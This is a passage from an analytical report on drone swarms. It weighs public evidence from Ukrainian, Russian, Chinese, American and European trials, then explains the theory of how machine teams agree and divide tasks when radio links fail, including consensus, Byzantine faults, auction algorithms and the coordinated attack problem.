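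These statements conflict less than they seem to, because only some units routinely use swarms, in groups of about three drones, while Lebedenko was talking about the whole army. Tsvok's statement is harder to reconcile with Fink's claim that Swarmer's early technology has been in combat since April 2024, though an army at war can test a system by using it. Tsvok also said that there was a lot he couldn't discuss, so the public record may be out of date.

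Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on anonymous interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers with front-line experience, drone developers and Australian officials. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it makes their accounts harder to check. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used up more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, or more than 2.4 million over the year. If a hundred units each flew a hundred three-drone missions with Swarmer's software in a year, that would be 30,000 individual drone flights. Even on that generous assumption, swarms would be a very small part of the drone war.

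The Ukrainian government is now trying to spread technology that is also simpler than a swarm. In October 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Sweden tests drone swarm technology*, seven teams of manufacturers showed officials software that could combine several dozen drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) announced plans to scale up a system in which an operator picks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each one by hand for the last few minutes.

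This is one operator with several partly autonomous aircraft, since the ministry does not describe any drone changing its task in response to another. That may be all a supply flight needs. The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion that was among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month, but the ministry does not give the starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown. The ministry also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare. This is an exaggeration, because they navigate using radio links, which an enemy can also try to jam.

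### Assaults without infantry

Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had carried out an assault with only ground robots and drones near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. More recently, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used heavy drones to drop ground robots up to 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, a tactic called Griffin, according to UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Had a Secret Weapon*. In another recent operation, marines flew an explosive robot across the Dnipro and destroyed a position used by Russian drone operators, according to the same outlet's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro*.

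UNITED24 Media belongs to a Ukrainian government initiative, so it has more reason to publicise successes than failures. Even if its accounts are complete, they are evidence that machines are replacing soldiers, not that the machines are coordinating with each other. When a drone carries a robot across a river, for example, people can plan the sequence and steer both machines, so neither machine has to respond to the other.

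A battlefield test near Bakhmut was at the other extreme of autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front about two years earlier with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers without anyone approving the individual attacks. The test was a one-off, and the claim comes from the company that made the drones. If true, it shows that each drone could act without a person, but it is unknown whether the ten also coordinated.

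### Russian and Chinese groups

Russia launches the largest groups of drones. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) puts recent waves of Shahed-type drones at almost a thousand a night. Zagorodnyuk is a former defence minister of Ukraine, which has to count these drones to defend itself. The available evidence suggests that these waves are salvos.

Some of Russia's long-range drones have come under closer human control. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink satellite links on these drones. According to Zagorodnyuk, this drew attention to the fact that pilots were now steering drones by live video at ranges once associated only with strategic weapons. Molloy describes another Russian method, in which a winged Molniya drone carries a smaller drone to a release point and the smaller one continues alone. Like the Ukrainian airdrops, this extends a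 machine's reach without much coordination.

Ukrainian specialists who examine wrecks have also reported mesh radios in some Russian drones. In a *mesh*, each radio passes on messages for the others, so a pilot's commands can travel from drone to drone over a longer distance. If one drone crashes, the radios find another path, but the remaining drones carry on as before unless software on board uses those links to change what they do. A mesh makes a swarm possible, but the drones also need such software to act as one. Ukraine wants the same equipment, and Kryzhanivska reports that it is looking for local developers of mesh modems.

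The Russian V2U drones, which take turns by sight, are a better candidate for a swarm. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, judged in an April 2026 report that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", though her judgement was about autonomy rather than coordination.

China has demonstrated groups of drones but has not used them in a war. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small winged drones together. State media publicised the flight, but footage of a formation cannot show whether the drones are adjusting to one another or following stored routes. A smaller civilian experiment, which researchers at Zhejiang University published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, is more informative. Ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest, each with its own sensors and computer,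 and each broadcast its planned path so that the others could avoid it. These drones did coordinate, in a place where satellite navigation works badly, though nobody was trying to jam them or shoot them down.

### American trials

In October 2016, three US fighter jets released a swarm of 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. According to GovConWire, the Defense Department claimed that the drones showed collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the group adjusts when it gains or loses a member. The test therefore combined a large group with strong coordination, but over a range that the US military controlled. OFFSET, a later programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, involved more than 300 machines in its final exercise, according to DefenceTalk.

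Buying such machines in quantity has been slower. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Seven months before the deadline, Robertson (2025) reported doubts about the programme in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Press reports later put deliveries by August 2025 in the hundreds. The Pentagon disclosed few quantities, so the exact shortfall is uncertain.

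American drone purchases are growing quickly. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition held this year, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). That would be far more drones than Replicator, but the planned purchase is evidence only of the program's size.

A separate project, Swarm Forge, works on coordination. In its first public test, on 8 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes one drone leading the other three to their targets, which blew up almost simultaneously. An official said that one operator had commanded drones of three types over a shared communication system. When asked, the official did not specify whether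 the drones had used AI.

The Pentagon released video of the test, and the explosions in it are clearly real. But simultaneous explosions are weak evidence that the drones coordinated, because they could have timed them with a shared clock. A better test would have been to remove the leader halfway through and see whether another drone took its place.

The software company Auterion, which supplied technology for the test, gave a somewhat different account. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports that the company dated the test to 13 January and counted three attacking drones against three targets. Auterion may have left the leader out of its count. It also called the test the first in the world in which a single operator used several small armed drones. Swarmer's combat missions in Ukraine make that hard to accept,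 unless the claim depends on some narrower detail.

Two months after the test, the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) wrote in its *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) that the United States lacked both the inventory and the doctrine for massed, coordinated, cheap robots. It invited companies to show drones from several manufacturers working together without a fixed script while communications were poor. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reported that the office also wanted decentralised control, so that losing one machine would not stop the rest. Each group needed at least four drones in the air, a low minimum that suggests the office considered coordination a harder problem than size.

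The companies were to demonstrate their systems at the Crucible event, also at Camp Blanding, from 22 to 26 June. The office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions, including Auterion, Anduril, Helsing and Lockheed Martin, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). Some were to fly and others only to watch, but all were to receive contracts to continue, so selection is not evidence that a system worked.

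The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it demonstrated its swarm software at the June event and that the software successfully delivered offensive and defensive capabilities. The company does not say how many drones flew, what they had to do or how often they failed.

Lockheed Martin gives more detail about a defensive system it took to an Army exercise called T-REX. A radar detects hostile drones, a truck launches a group of defending drones, and software calculates where each should fly to form an aerial barrier. When the hostile group splits or speeds up, the software recalculates the positions and the barrier changes shape. The defenders also steer around one another. If the description is accurate, the defenders are a swarm, though a central module may make most of the decisions.

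Two drones temporarily lost their connections during the trial, but the company reports that the barrier remained effective. This is one of the few failures that any manufacturer has disclosed. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many drones took part, since losing two out of six is a much more severe test than losing two out of sixty. The company also reports that drones locked on to their targets, which it describes as "establishing the ability for active intercepts", but this does not mean that they intercepted anything.

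In November the Pentagon announced progress on its orchestrator. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon emphasised that the software should work with any make of vehicle. As with Crucible, the public knows the programme's purpose but has little evidence of how well the software performs.

### European trials

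Auterion had shown a larger group of drones in Munich a month before the Florida test. Eight short-range drones and two winged ones, from three manufacturers, all ran the company's software under human guidance. DroneXL (2025) reports that each drone understood the mission, the targets and the timing. Combining different makes is useful because an army that buys from several suppliers can't assume that its drones will work together. But Auterion was presenting to government customers, and a company chooses what to show them. The Munich and Florida tests also used the same software, so neither independently supports the other.

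British companies took four months to develop a group of eight quadcopters, which they tested in Wales. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that two drones scouted ahead while the other six tracked targets, and a person gave permission to strike. The different roles are a promising sign of coordination, though engineers can assign them before take-off. The group would show stronger coordination if one of the other six took over when a scout failed.

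In this year's Army Warfighting Experiment, the British Army connected British, American and Australian swarms. A British swarm sent its findings to a British server, which passed them on to American and Australian servers. The Army calls this a breakthrough, and it could be very useful to allied commanders. The experiment showed that allies can share what their drones see. Because the three countries took turns flying their missions, it did not show that three swarms in the air together can divide up a task. Next year's experiment will add virtual drones to the real ones to imitate a swarm of realistic size.

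The Swedish trial of September 2026 involved more autonomy and less coordination. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it successfully, relying on a map drawn by a person, which shaped where the drone could act. The trial used a single drone, so it provides no evidence about swarms. Militarnyi describes a separate Swedish swarm project as letting one person make the key decisions for a whole group.

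### How much coordination each case demonstrates

The table rates only what the public evidence supports. A group rated "unknown" may coordinate well.

| Case | Number of machines | Individual autonomy | Coordination demonstrated | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer missions, Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | Medium: people approve attacks | Strong: drones settle order and timing and replace one another | Journalists, an officer, the company |
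| Ukrainian cargo flights, 2026 | Not disclosed | Medium: pilot takes over at the end | Weak: software plans separate routes | Defence ministry |
| Ukrainian air-dropped robots | At least 2 | Unknown | Weak: one machine carries another | State-backed media |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | 10 | High: no approval of attacks | Unknown | Manufacturer |
| Russian Shahed waves | Almost 1,000 a night | Mostly low: set routes, some live pilots | None shown | Ukrainian observation |
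| Russian V2U drones | Small groups | High | Some: drones take turns by sight | Outside analysts |
| Chinese winged drones, 2017 | 119 | Unknown | Unknown | State media |
| Zhejiang University forest flight, 2022 | 10 | High: sensing and planning on board | Strong: drones share their planned paths | Published experiment |
| Perdix release, 2016 | 103 | Medium: drones find their own paths | Strong | Defense Department |
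| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | 4 | Not disclosed | Some: three drones follow a leader | Official video, the company |
| Crucible, June 2026 | At least 4 per group required | Unknown | Unknown | One participant's claim |
| Lockheed Martin barrier, 2026 | Not disclosed | Medium | Strong, if the description is accurate | The company |
| Munich, December 2025 | 10 | Medium: people guide the group | Probably strong | The company |
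| Wales, 2026 | 8 | Medium: a person approves attacks | Some: drones have different roles | Newspaper report |
| Swedish trial, September 2026 | 1 | High, within a map drawn by a person | None possible | Press report |

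## How a group agrees and divides work when links fail

Machines that adjust to one another must repeatedly agree on what the situation is and which machine will do what. This is fairly easy while every radio link works. Few organisations that run drone trials disclose what happens when links fail, but computer scientists and control engineers have studied the problem since the 1970s and have proved some results.

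### A shared goal and partial views

The standard formal model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the observations each may receive, and a single reward for the whole team, which gives the agents the same goal. It also specifies how likely each combination of actions is to change the state, and how likely each agent is to make a given observation as a result. Each agent must choose its actions from its own observations, and a teammate's message helps only if it arrives and becomes one of those observations.

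A solution is a *joint policy*, which gives each agent an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. Suppose two drones search a wood. Every minute, each drone turns left or right, and its sensor then reports something or nothing. Over five decisions, a drone can face 31 observation sequences, so it has 2^31 possible policies, or about two billion. The pair has about 5 × 10^18 joint policies, and with ten decisions that number grows to 616 digits.

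Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method avoids this explosion in every case. With two or more agents and a fixed number of steps, the problem is complete for the class nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Solving the hardest cases probably takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), though this claim rests on an unproved assumption.

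Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles are compatible under rules about which tiles may touch. Neither agent can tell which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same correct pattern for the entire grid. Forty steps are enough to pick two squares from a grid of more than a million, so a problem with few steps can require solving a very large puzzle.

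A single agent with a partial view has an easier task than a team because it can compress everything it has observed into one estimate of the state of the world. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that a team generally has no such estimate, since the right action for one member depends on what the others have observed. If the drones could share every observation instantly, they would face the same problem as a single agent, but each broken link moves them further from that easier case.

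The theorem concerns only exact solutions in the worst case, but exact solutions are often impractical to compute even when a central planner has all the information. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, used a commercial solver to look for the best way to assign 15 subtasks to five robots. If each subtask needs one robot, there are about 30 billion possible assignments, even ignoring order, and the solver took more than 600 seconds. Their scheduler assigns about 16 subtasks at a time in 0.6 seconds on average, because it plans only a short way ahead and then replans.

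### Agreeing on a number

*Consensus* is the process by which separate agents reach the same estimate or decision by exchanging messages. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the theory of a simple version in which each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours:

x_i ← x_i + ε Σ (x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is agent i's estimate, the sum is over the neighbours j whose messages agent i receives, and ε is a small positive number that sets the step size.

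Suppose three drones fly in a line, and each can exchange messages only with its immediate neighbours. Their estimates of how far east of a harbour a lifeboat has drifted are 0, 3 and 12 kilometres. Let ε be 1/3. The first drone moves its estimate a third of the way from 0 to 3, to 1. The second adds up its differences from both neighbours, −3 and +9, and moves its estimate by a third of the total, from 3 to 5. The third moves its estimate from 12 to 9.

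| Round | All three drones adjust | Third drone stays at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 3, 12 | 0, 3, 12 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 5, 12 |
| 2 | 2.3, 5, 7.7 | 2.3, 6, 12 |
| 3 | 3.2, 5, 6.8 | 3.6, 6.8, 12 |
| Eventually | 5, 5, 5 | 12, 12, 12 |

When all three drones adjust, their estimates approach the original average of 5. The average stays the same in each round because whatever one drone gains across a link, its neighbour loses. No drone needs to know how many others there are. However, the step size ε must be small. With ε = 1, the estimates become (3, 9, 3), then (9, −3, 9), then (−3, 21, −3), and swing more and more widely.

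The effect of lost messages depends on which ones are lost and for how long. If the first two drones miss each other's messages in the first round, the average is still 5 and agreement takes longer. If only the message from the first drone to the second is lost, the estimates become 1, 6 and 9. Their average is now 5.33, so the drones will agree on that instead of 5 and have no way to detect the error. If the link between the first two drones fails permanently at the start, the first stays at 0 while the others settle on 7.5.

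The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the third drone never moves from 12, perhaps because its sensor has frozen. The other two drift to 12, although the original estimates averaged 5. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that the same effect lets one agent act as a leader. If two leaders hold different values, the group cannot agree. For example, with the first drone fixed at 0 and the third at 12, the second ends up at 6.

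Agents can reach consensus without every pair communicating directly. In an example from the same paper, a million agents with six neighbours each can still find their common average using about three million links, compared with 500 billion if every pair were linked. Agreement takes longer with fewer links, and how long depends on how well the network is connected. With ε = 1/3, three drones in a line reduce their disagreement to a tenth of its initial value in about six rounds, while twelve in a line need about a hundred. If all twelve can hear one another, they can set ε to 1/12 and reach the average in a single round. A few long links across a large network also speed up agreement considerably, but in the air long links are the easiest to jam.

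### Faulty members

A drone with a frozen sensor sends all its neighbours the same reading, but a captured or badly damaged drone might send them different messages. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine* fault. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signed messages, a group can be sure of agreement despite *f* Byzantine members only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members in total. A group therefore needs at least four drones to tolerate one faulty member and seven to tolerate two, and a group of twelve can tolerate at most three.

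Three drones cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose drone A has to send drones B and C a direction to search. B receives "north" from A, but C reports that it received "south". B cannot tell whether A sent different orders or C is passing on a false one. If C is faulty, B must go north, because A is working and that was its order. B has the same information if A is faulty, so it must go north then too. By the same reasoning, C must go south if it received "south" from A. A faulty A can therefore send the two working drones in opposite directions.

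A fourth drone resolves the conflict. If A sends "north" to B and C but "south" to D, they compare messages and each counts two norths and one south. If D is faulty instead and reports A's order of "north" as "south", B and C each still have two reports of north against one of south. This assumes that every drone can reach every other and that messages arrive on time. Digital signatures remove the need for the fourth drone, because B and C can show each other A's contradictory orders and neither can forge one.

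Radio may also make the problem milder. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) distinguishes Byzantine agents from "malicious" ones, which can send false values but must send the same value to all their neighbours. A drone that broadcasts to everyone in range is closer to a malicious agent, unless it can aim its transmissions.

A common protection for averaging is to ignore extreme values. Under the W-MSR rule, each agent discards up to *F* of the highest received values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest below it, then averages the rest. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that this works despite *F* misbehaving neighbours per agent if the network is "(2*F* + 1)-robust". In such a network, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside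 its group. Five drones that can all hear one another meet the condition for *F* = 1. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) adds that the same condition is enough when the network contains *F* Byzantine members in total.

The three drones in a line do not meet this condition. With *F* = 1, the drones at the ends each discard the only value they receive, and the middle drone discards both of its values. The estimates therefore never change from 0, 3 and 12, even though no drone is faulty. *Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) shows that the same can happen in networks with many more links, if they form two clusters and each member has only one neighbour in the other cluster.

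Protection against faulty members therefore requires many links, which an opponent can remove by jamming. The rule can also discard a correct estimate. If only one of ten drones flies close enough to see the lifeboat, the others may ignore its estimate because it is an extreme value.

### Dividing the work by auction

*Task allocation* decides which agent does which task. Suppose drones A and B must search two zones, and each zone needs only one drone. The table gives the time each drone would need for each zone, including travel.

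| | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Drone B | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

An obvious method is to assign the quickest pairing of drone and zone first. Drone A takes zone 1 for 2 minutes, which leaves B with zone 2 for 9, a total of 11 minutes. In the best plan, A takes zone 2 and B takes zone 1, for 3 minutes each, a total of 6. A takes one minute longer than before, but B saves six, and the search ends after 3 minutes instead of 9. If the drones have no link and each picks its own quickest task, both search zone 1 and zone 2 is left unsearched.

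In an auction, each drone bids on the tasks according to how well it could do them, and the highest bidder wins. Choi, Brunet and How removed the need for an auctioneer in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). Their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) alternates between two phases, which *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) describes in a version for satellites. In the first phase, each agent builds an ordered list of tasks, its *bundle*, by repeatedly adding the task that would increase its score the most. The agents do not communicate during this phase, so their bundles often overlap. In the second phase, they exchange lists of the highest known bids and their bidders, and each agent gives up any task on which another has outbid it. It also gives up every task it added after that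 one, because it based those bids on doing the lost task first. The phases repeat until nothing changes.

Choi and colleagues proved that this process reaches an assignment without conflicts, and that its total score is at least 50% of the best possible. The 50% guarantee requires that the agents have the same accurate information about the tasks, and that the network stay connected long enough for the bids to spread. The scores must also have *diminishing gains*, which means that a task never adds more to a larger bundle than it would to a smaller one contained in it. Aerial photographs of overlapping ground usually meet this condition. If a drone must take two photographs to measure depth, they do not meet it, because the second adds more value than the first.

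The guarantee also holds only when the group maximizes a score, not when it minimizes a total such as minutes. If each drone in the example scores 10 minus its minutes, choosing the highest score first yields 8 + 1 = 9 points. The best plan yields 7 + 7 = 14, so the simple method achieves 64% of the maximum. When the group minimizes minutes, there is no limit to how much worse than the best plan the simple method can be. If drone B needed 99 minutes for zone 2, the simple method would take a total of 101 minutes, while the best plan would still take 6.

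Some scores break the condition. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), satellites score bundles with a scheduling program, and the scores do not always have diminishing gains. The algorithm "warps" the bids so that the satellites can still reach agreement. But the warped bids no longer measure exactly what each observation is worth, so agreement alone does not show that the satellites have chosen well.

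Missing information weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) points out that an agent that has not received the others' assignments overestimates what its next task will add. Let η be the sum of what the agents expected to gain, divided by what the group actually gained. If adding a task never lowers the score, and adds less the more tasks are already assigned, the usual argument for such methods guarantees at least 1/(1 + η) of the best possible result. With full information, η is 1 and the guarantee is 50%. Suppose two drones each expect to photograph ten square kilometres of new ground, but their areas overlap by four square kilometres. They expected 20 and obtained 16, so η is 1.25 and the guarantee falls to 44%.

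These are worst cases, and typical results are much better. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested CBBA in 4,000 simulated worlds and found median results of 81 to 84% of the exact optimum, depending on the size of the swarm. A new variant, in which robots bid on groups of nearby tasks, reached about 97%. Because the paper introduces that variant, the tests may have been chosen to favor it, but the figures for CBBA agree with the theory.

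### Why more messages do not bring certainty

If drones A and B should each change places only when the other does, each must be sure that the other has agreed. Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse this difficulty in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

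The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he is sure the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But the second general cannot be sure the confirmation arrived, and he knows the first will not attack without it. He therefore waits for a confirmation of the confirmation. This continues without end, so the generals never attack even if every message arrives.

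To prove this, suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it succeeds. That number is at least one, because the second general must hear of the plan. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it did not. Since the procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other must then attack without receiving the last message. The procedure would therefore succeed with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

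The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A machine "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with the machine's own records. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge.

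Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to show how much one missing level of knowledge can matter. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not his own. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that he himself is. Both say no. Each then realises that the other would have said yes if he had seen a clean forehead, so both say yes when the father asks again. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

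A radio broadcast resembles the father's announcement but is less effective, because a drone cannot see whether its neighbour's receiver is working, as the children can see each other listening.

The theorem rules out certainty, but the risk of one general attacking alone can still be very small. Suppose the first general commits to attacking at dawn and sends ten messengers, each with an even chance of getting through. The second attacks if any of them arrives, so the first attacks alone less than once in a thousand attempts. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and extra messengers do not help if one patrol or jammer blocks the whole valley.

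### Arrangements that do not need certainty

*Common knowledge revisited* states more generally that when message delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication. Anything that must be common knowledge among the drones should therefore be in their software before they take off. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* stresses that the coordinated attack problem assumes the generals have no initial plan. If they had agreed the evening before to attack at dawn, they would not have needed the messenger.

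Drones A and B can do the same. If both leave with the instruction that A searches zone 2 and B searches zone 1 unless they receive new orders, they achieve the best total, six minutes, without exchanging messages. But if B crashes on the way, zone 1 remains unsearched.

A time limit helps with this. B can transmit a short signal every few seconds, and A can treat a long silence as a sign that B has failed. Silence may also mean that only the radio has failed, so designers must decide which mistake they prefer. A spends two extra minutes searching a zone again if it wrongly treats B as lost, but nobody searches the zone if A wrongly treats B as working. For a search, the sensible default is to assume the loss and accept some duplication. Even if A has to do everything itself, it finishes in about five minutes plus the wait, assuming the travel times stay the same.

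For other tasks, a drone that loses contact should hold back by default, because doing the task twice would do more damage than leaving it undone. Two drones can photograph the same field without harm, but they should not land on the same pad at the same moment or both drop their only spare batteries to the same robot.

Designers can also design agents that don't have to act simultaneously. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge, which systems can often achieve, for agents that need to act only within a fixed interval of each other, or only eventually. For example, if twelve drones must change radio channel, they could listen on both the old and the new channel for two minutes, so that it doesn't matter which changes first.

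### Experiments with unreliable links

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods for dividing work among four simulated robots that had to visit ten known targets on a grid. The comparison covered 112,500 missions under 25 link conditions, including random message loss, bursts of loss and signals that faded with distance.

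In a separate test, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan before setting off. A plan counted only if it assigned every target to exactly one robot. It was "stable" if it also stayed the same through a series of later checks. The table shows how five of the methods performed in 100 attempts.

| Method | How the robots divide the targets | Complete plans, perfect links | Complete plans, half of messages lost | Stable plans, half of messages lost |
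|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | A version of CBBA in which robots need not act in step | 100 | 35 | 9 |
| PI | Bids based on how much each target lengthens a route | 97 | 18 | 3 |
| DGA | Robots breed and exchange whole team plans | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| HIPC | Each robot predicts the team's plan, then checks it with others | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | Each robot computes the best matching for the whole team and follows its own part | 100 | 100 | 100 |

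The two perfect scores make sense because every robot started with the same correct list of targets and positions. Robots running DMCHBA could therefore compute the same answer separately, without sending allocation messages that might be lost. In the two-zone example, drones that both have the table of times could likewise each work out that A should take zone 2. The test shows that shared information can replace negotiation, but not that the robots could get that information over a bad link.

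Once the robots were moving, DGA did best at keeping the longest route short, although it had almost never produced a complete plan at 50% loss. When the loss rate rose from zero to 40%, its average longest route grew by 11%, from 21.9 to 24.4 steps, while DMCHBA's grew by 13%. The robots kept revising their plans, and a target counted as visited when any robot reached it, so early disagreements led mostly to wasted journeys and the team could still finish. Across all the impaired conditions, DGA averaged 1.35 duplicate visits per mission and DMCHBA averaged 1.71.

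In the simulation, robots told their neighbours which cell they would enter next, and those messages always arrived. The results therefore do not show whether robots would avoid collisions if jamming also blocked these messages.

How far ahead the robots should plan also depends on how reliable their links are. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary varied the maximum number of tasks in each robot's bundle. With perfect links, raising the limit from one to twelve reduced the team's total travel by 19% for ACBBA and 23% for PI. When a quarter of messages were lost, the best limit for both was two. Keeping the long bundles then increased total travel by 14% and 7%, and made the longest route 30% and 42% longer. A robot with a long list has more commitments that may be out of date, and the others may not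 learn when it drops one. HIPC still benefited from long bundles, probably because each robot could predict much of what the others would do. Engineers who tune a team using good radios may therefore choose settings that worsen its performance when messages are lost.

Lost or outdated messages affect some tasks far more than others. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) includes a navigation task in which agents depend on messages to learn where to go. The agents reached 96.7% of their waypoints with perfect communication, but only 10.0% when 80% of packets were lost. Sending each message twice raised this to 21.9%, because it cut the chance of losing a message entirely from 80% to 64%. With outdated information, the agents reached 2.5%, slightly fewer than the 3.6% they reached by wandering at random without messages. Lost packets hardly affected a perception task in the same benchmark, because the agents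 combined their reports by keeping the highest value for each location, so a missing report did not corrupt the others.

Robots may need very little communication to search an area. In *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments* (2026), six simulated robots covered a map in an average of 228 steps without any messages and 201 with full communication. When four of the six gradually dropped out, the times were nearly equal, at 329 steps without messages and 331 with full communication. The paper compares these increases, by factors of 1.4 and 1.6, with the threefold increase expected from a team a third of the size. That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the lost robots had worked for part of the mission. The paper also simulated 200 agents, each covering a small part of a larger map.

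*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) compared several variants of CBBA in a simulated rescue mission. With 30% packet loss and limited bandwidth, the event-triggered version completed 32,287 rescues, while one of the weaker variants completed 22,348. Its lead was similar when agents failed permanently at random. The variants ranked in the same order as they did with good links, so the choice of method mattered more in these tests than the losses did.

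Agents can also learn to coordinate through trial and error in simulation, an approach called *multi-agent reinforcement learning*. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) trained policies for warehouse robots that work in groups. When a message from another group fails to arrive, a neural network with a memory of earlier messages predicts the missing information. The researchers tested teams of 40 to 100 simulated robots with 20% communication loss and observed no collisions. A separate safety filter checked each movement and changed fewer than 8% of them, which suggests that most of the policy's movements were already safe. However, the filter may have prevented collisions that the policy would have caused on its own. Warehouse traffic is also orderly, and a policy trained to predict it may do worse when something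 unfamiliar happens.

Experiments with physical robots remain much smaller. *CoCoPlan* (2026) used radios that form their own network to coordinate four ground robots in an office, where they delivered items, cleaned and looked for faults. In a simulated disaster area, two drones and four ground robots completed 12 tasks in 248 seconds. These trials show that six machines of different kinds can divide up new tasks over real radios as the tasks arise. The links in both trials had to work despite the building and the distances between robots, which is easier than working despite an opponent who chooses when and where to jam them.

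## Behaviour that belongs to the group and not to any member

A team can exchange messages reliably and divide its work well but still do something that none of its designers wanted. *Group-level behaviour* is a property of the team that nobody can determine by examining a single member. For example, checking whether a team of drones photographed a whole valley requires their combined flight logs, because each log covers only the ground that one drone photographed.

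Designers script some group behaviour and leave the rest to arise from how the machines react to one another. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses "collective behaviour" for anything several robots do jointly, and "emergent behaviour" for what arises from their local interactions without being written into the instructions of any robot or central controller. The Olympic light show was collective but not emergent, because it was scripted.

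### What the whole team must get right

| Requirement | What engineers must check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within an area | Each machine by itself | No drone crosses the edge of the search area |
| Separation | Every pair of machines | Twenty drones form 190 pairs |
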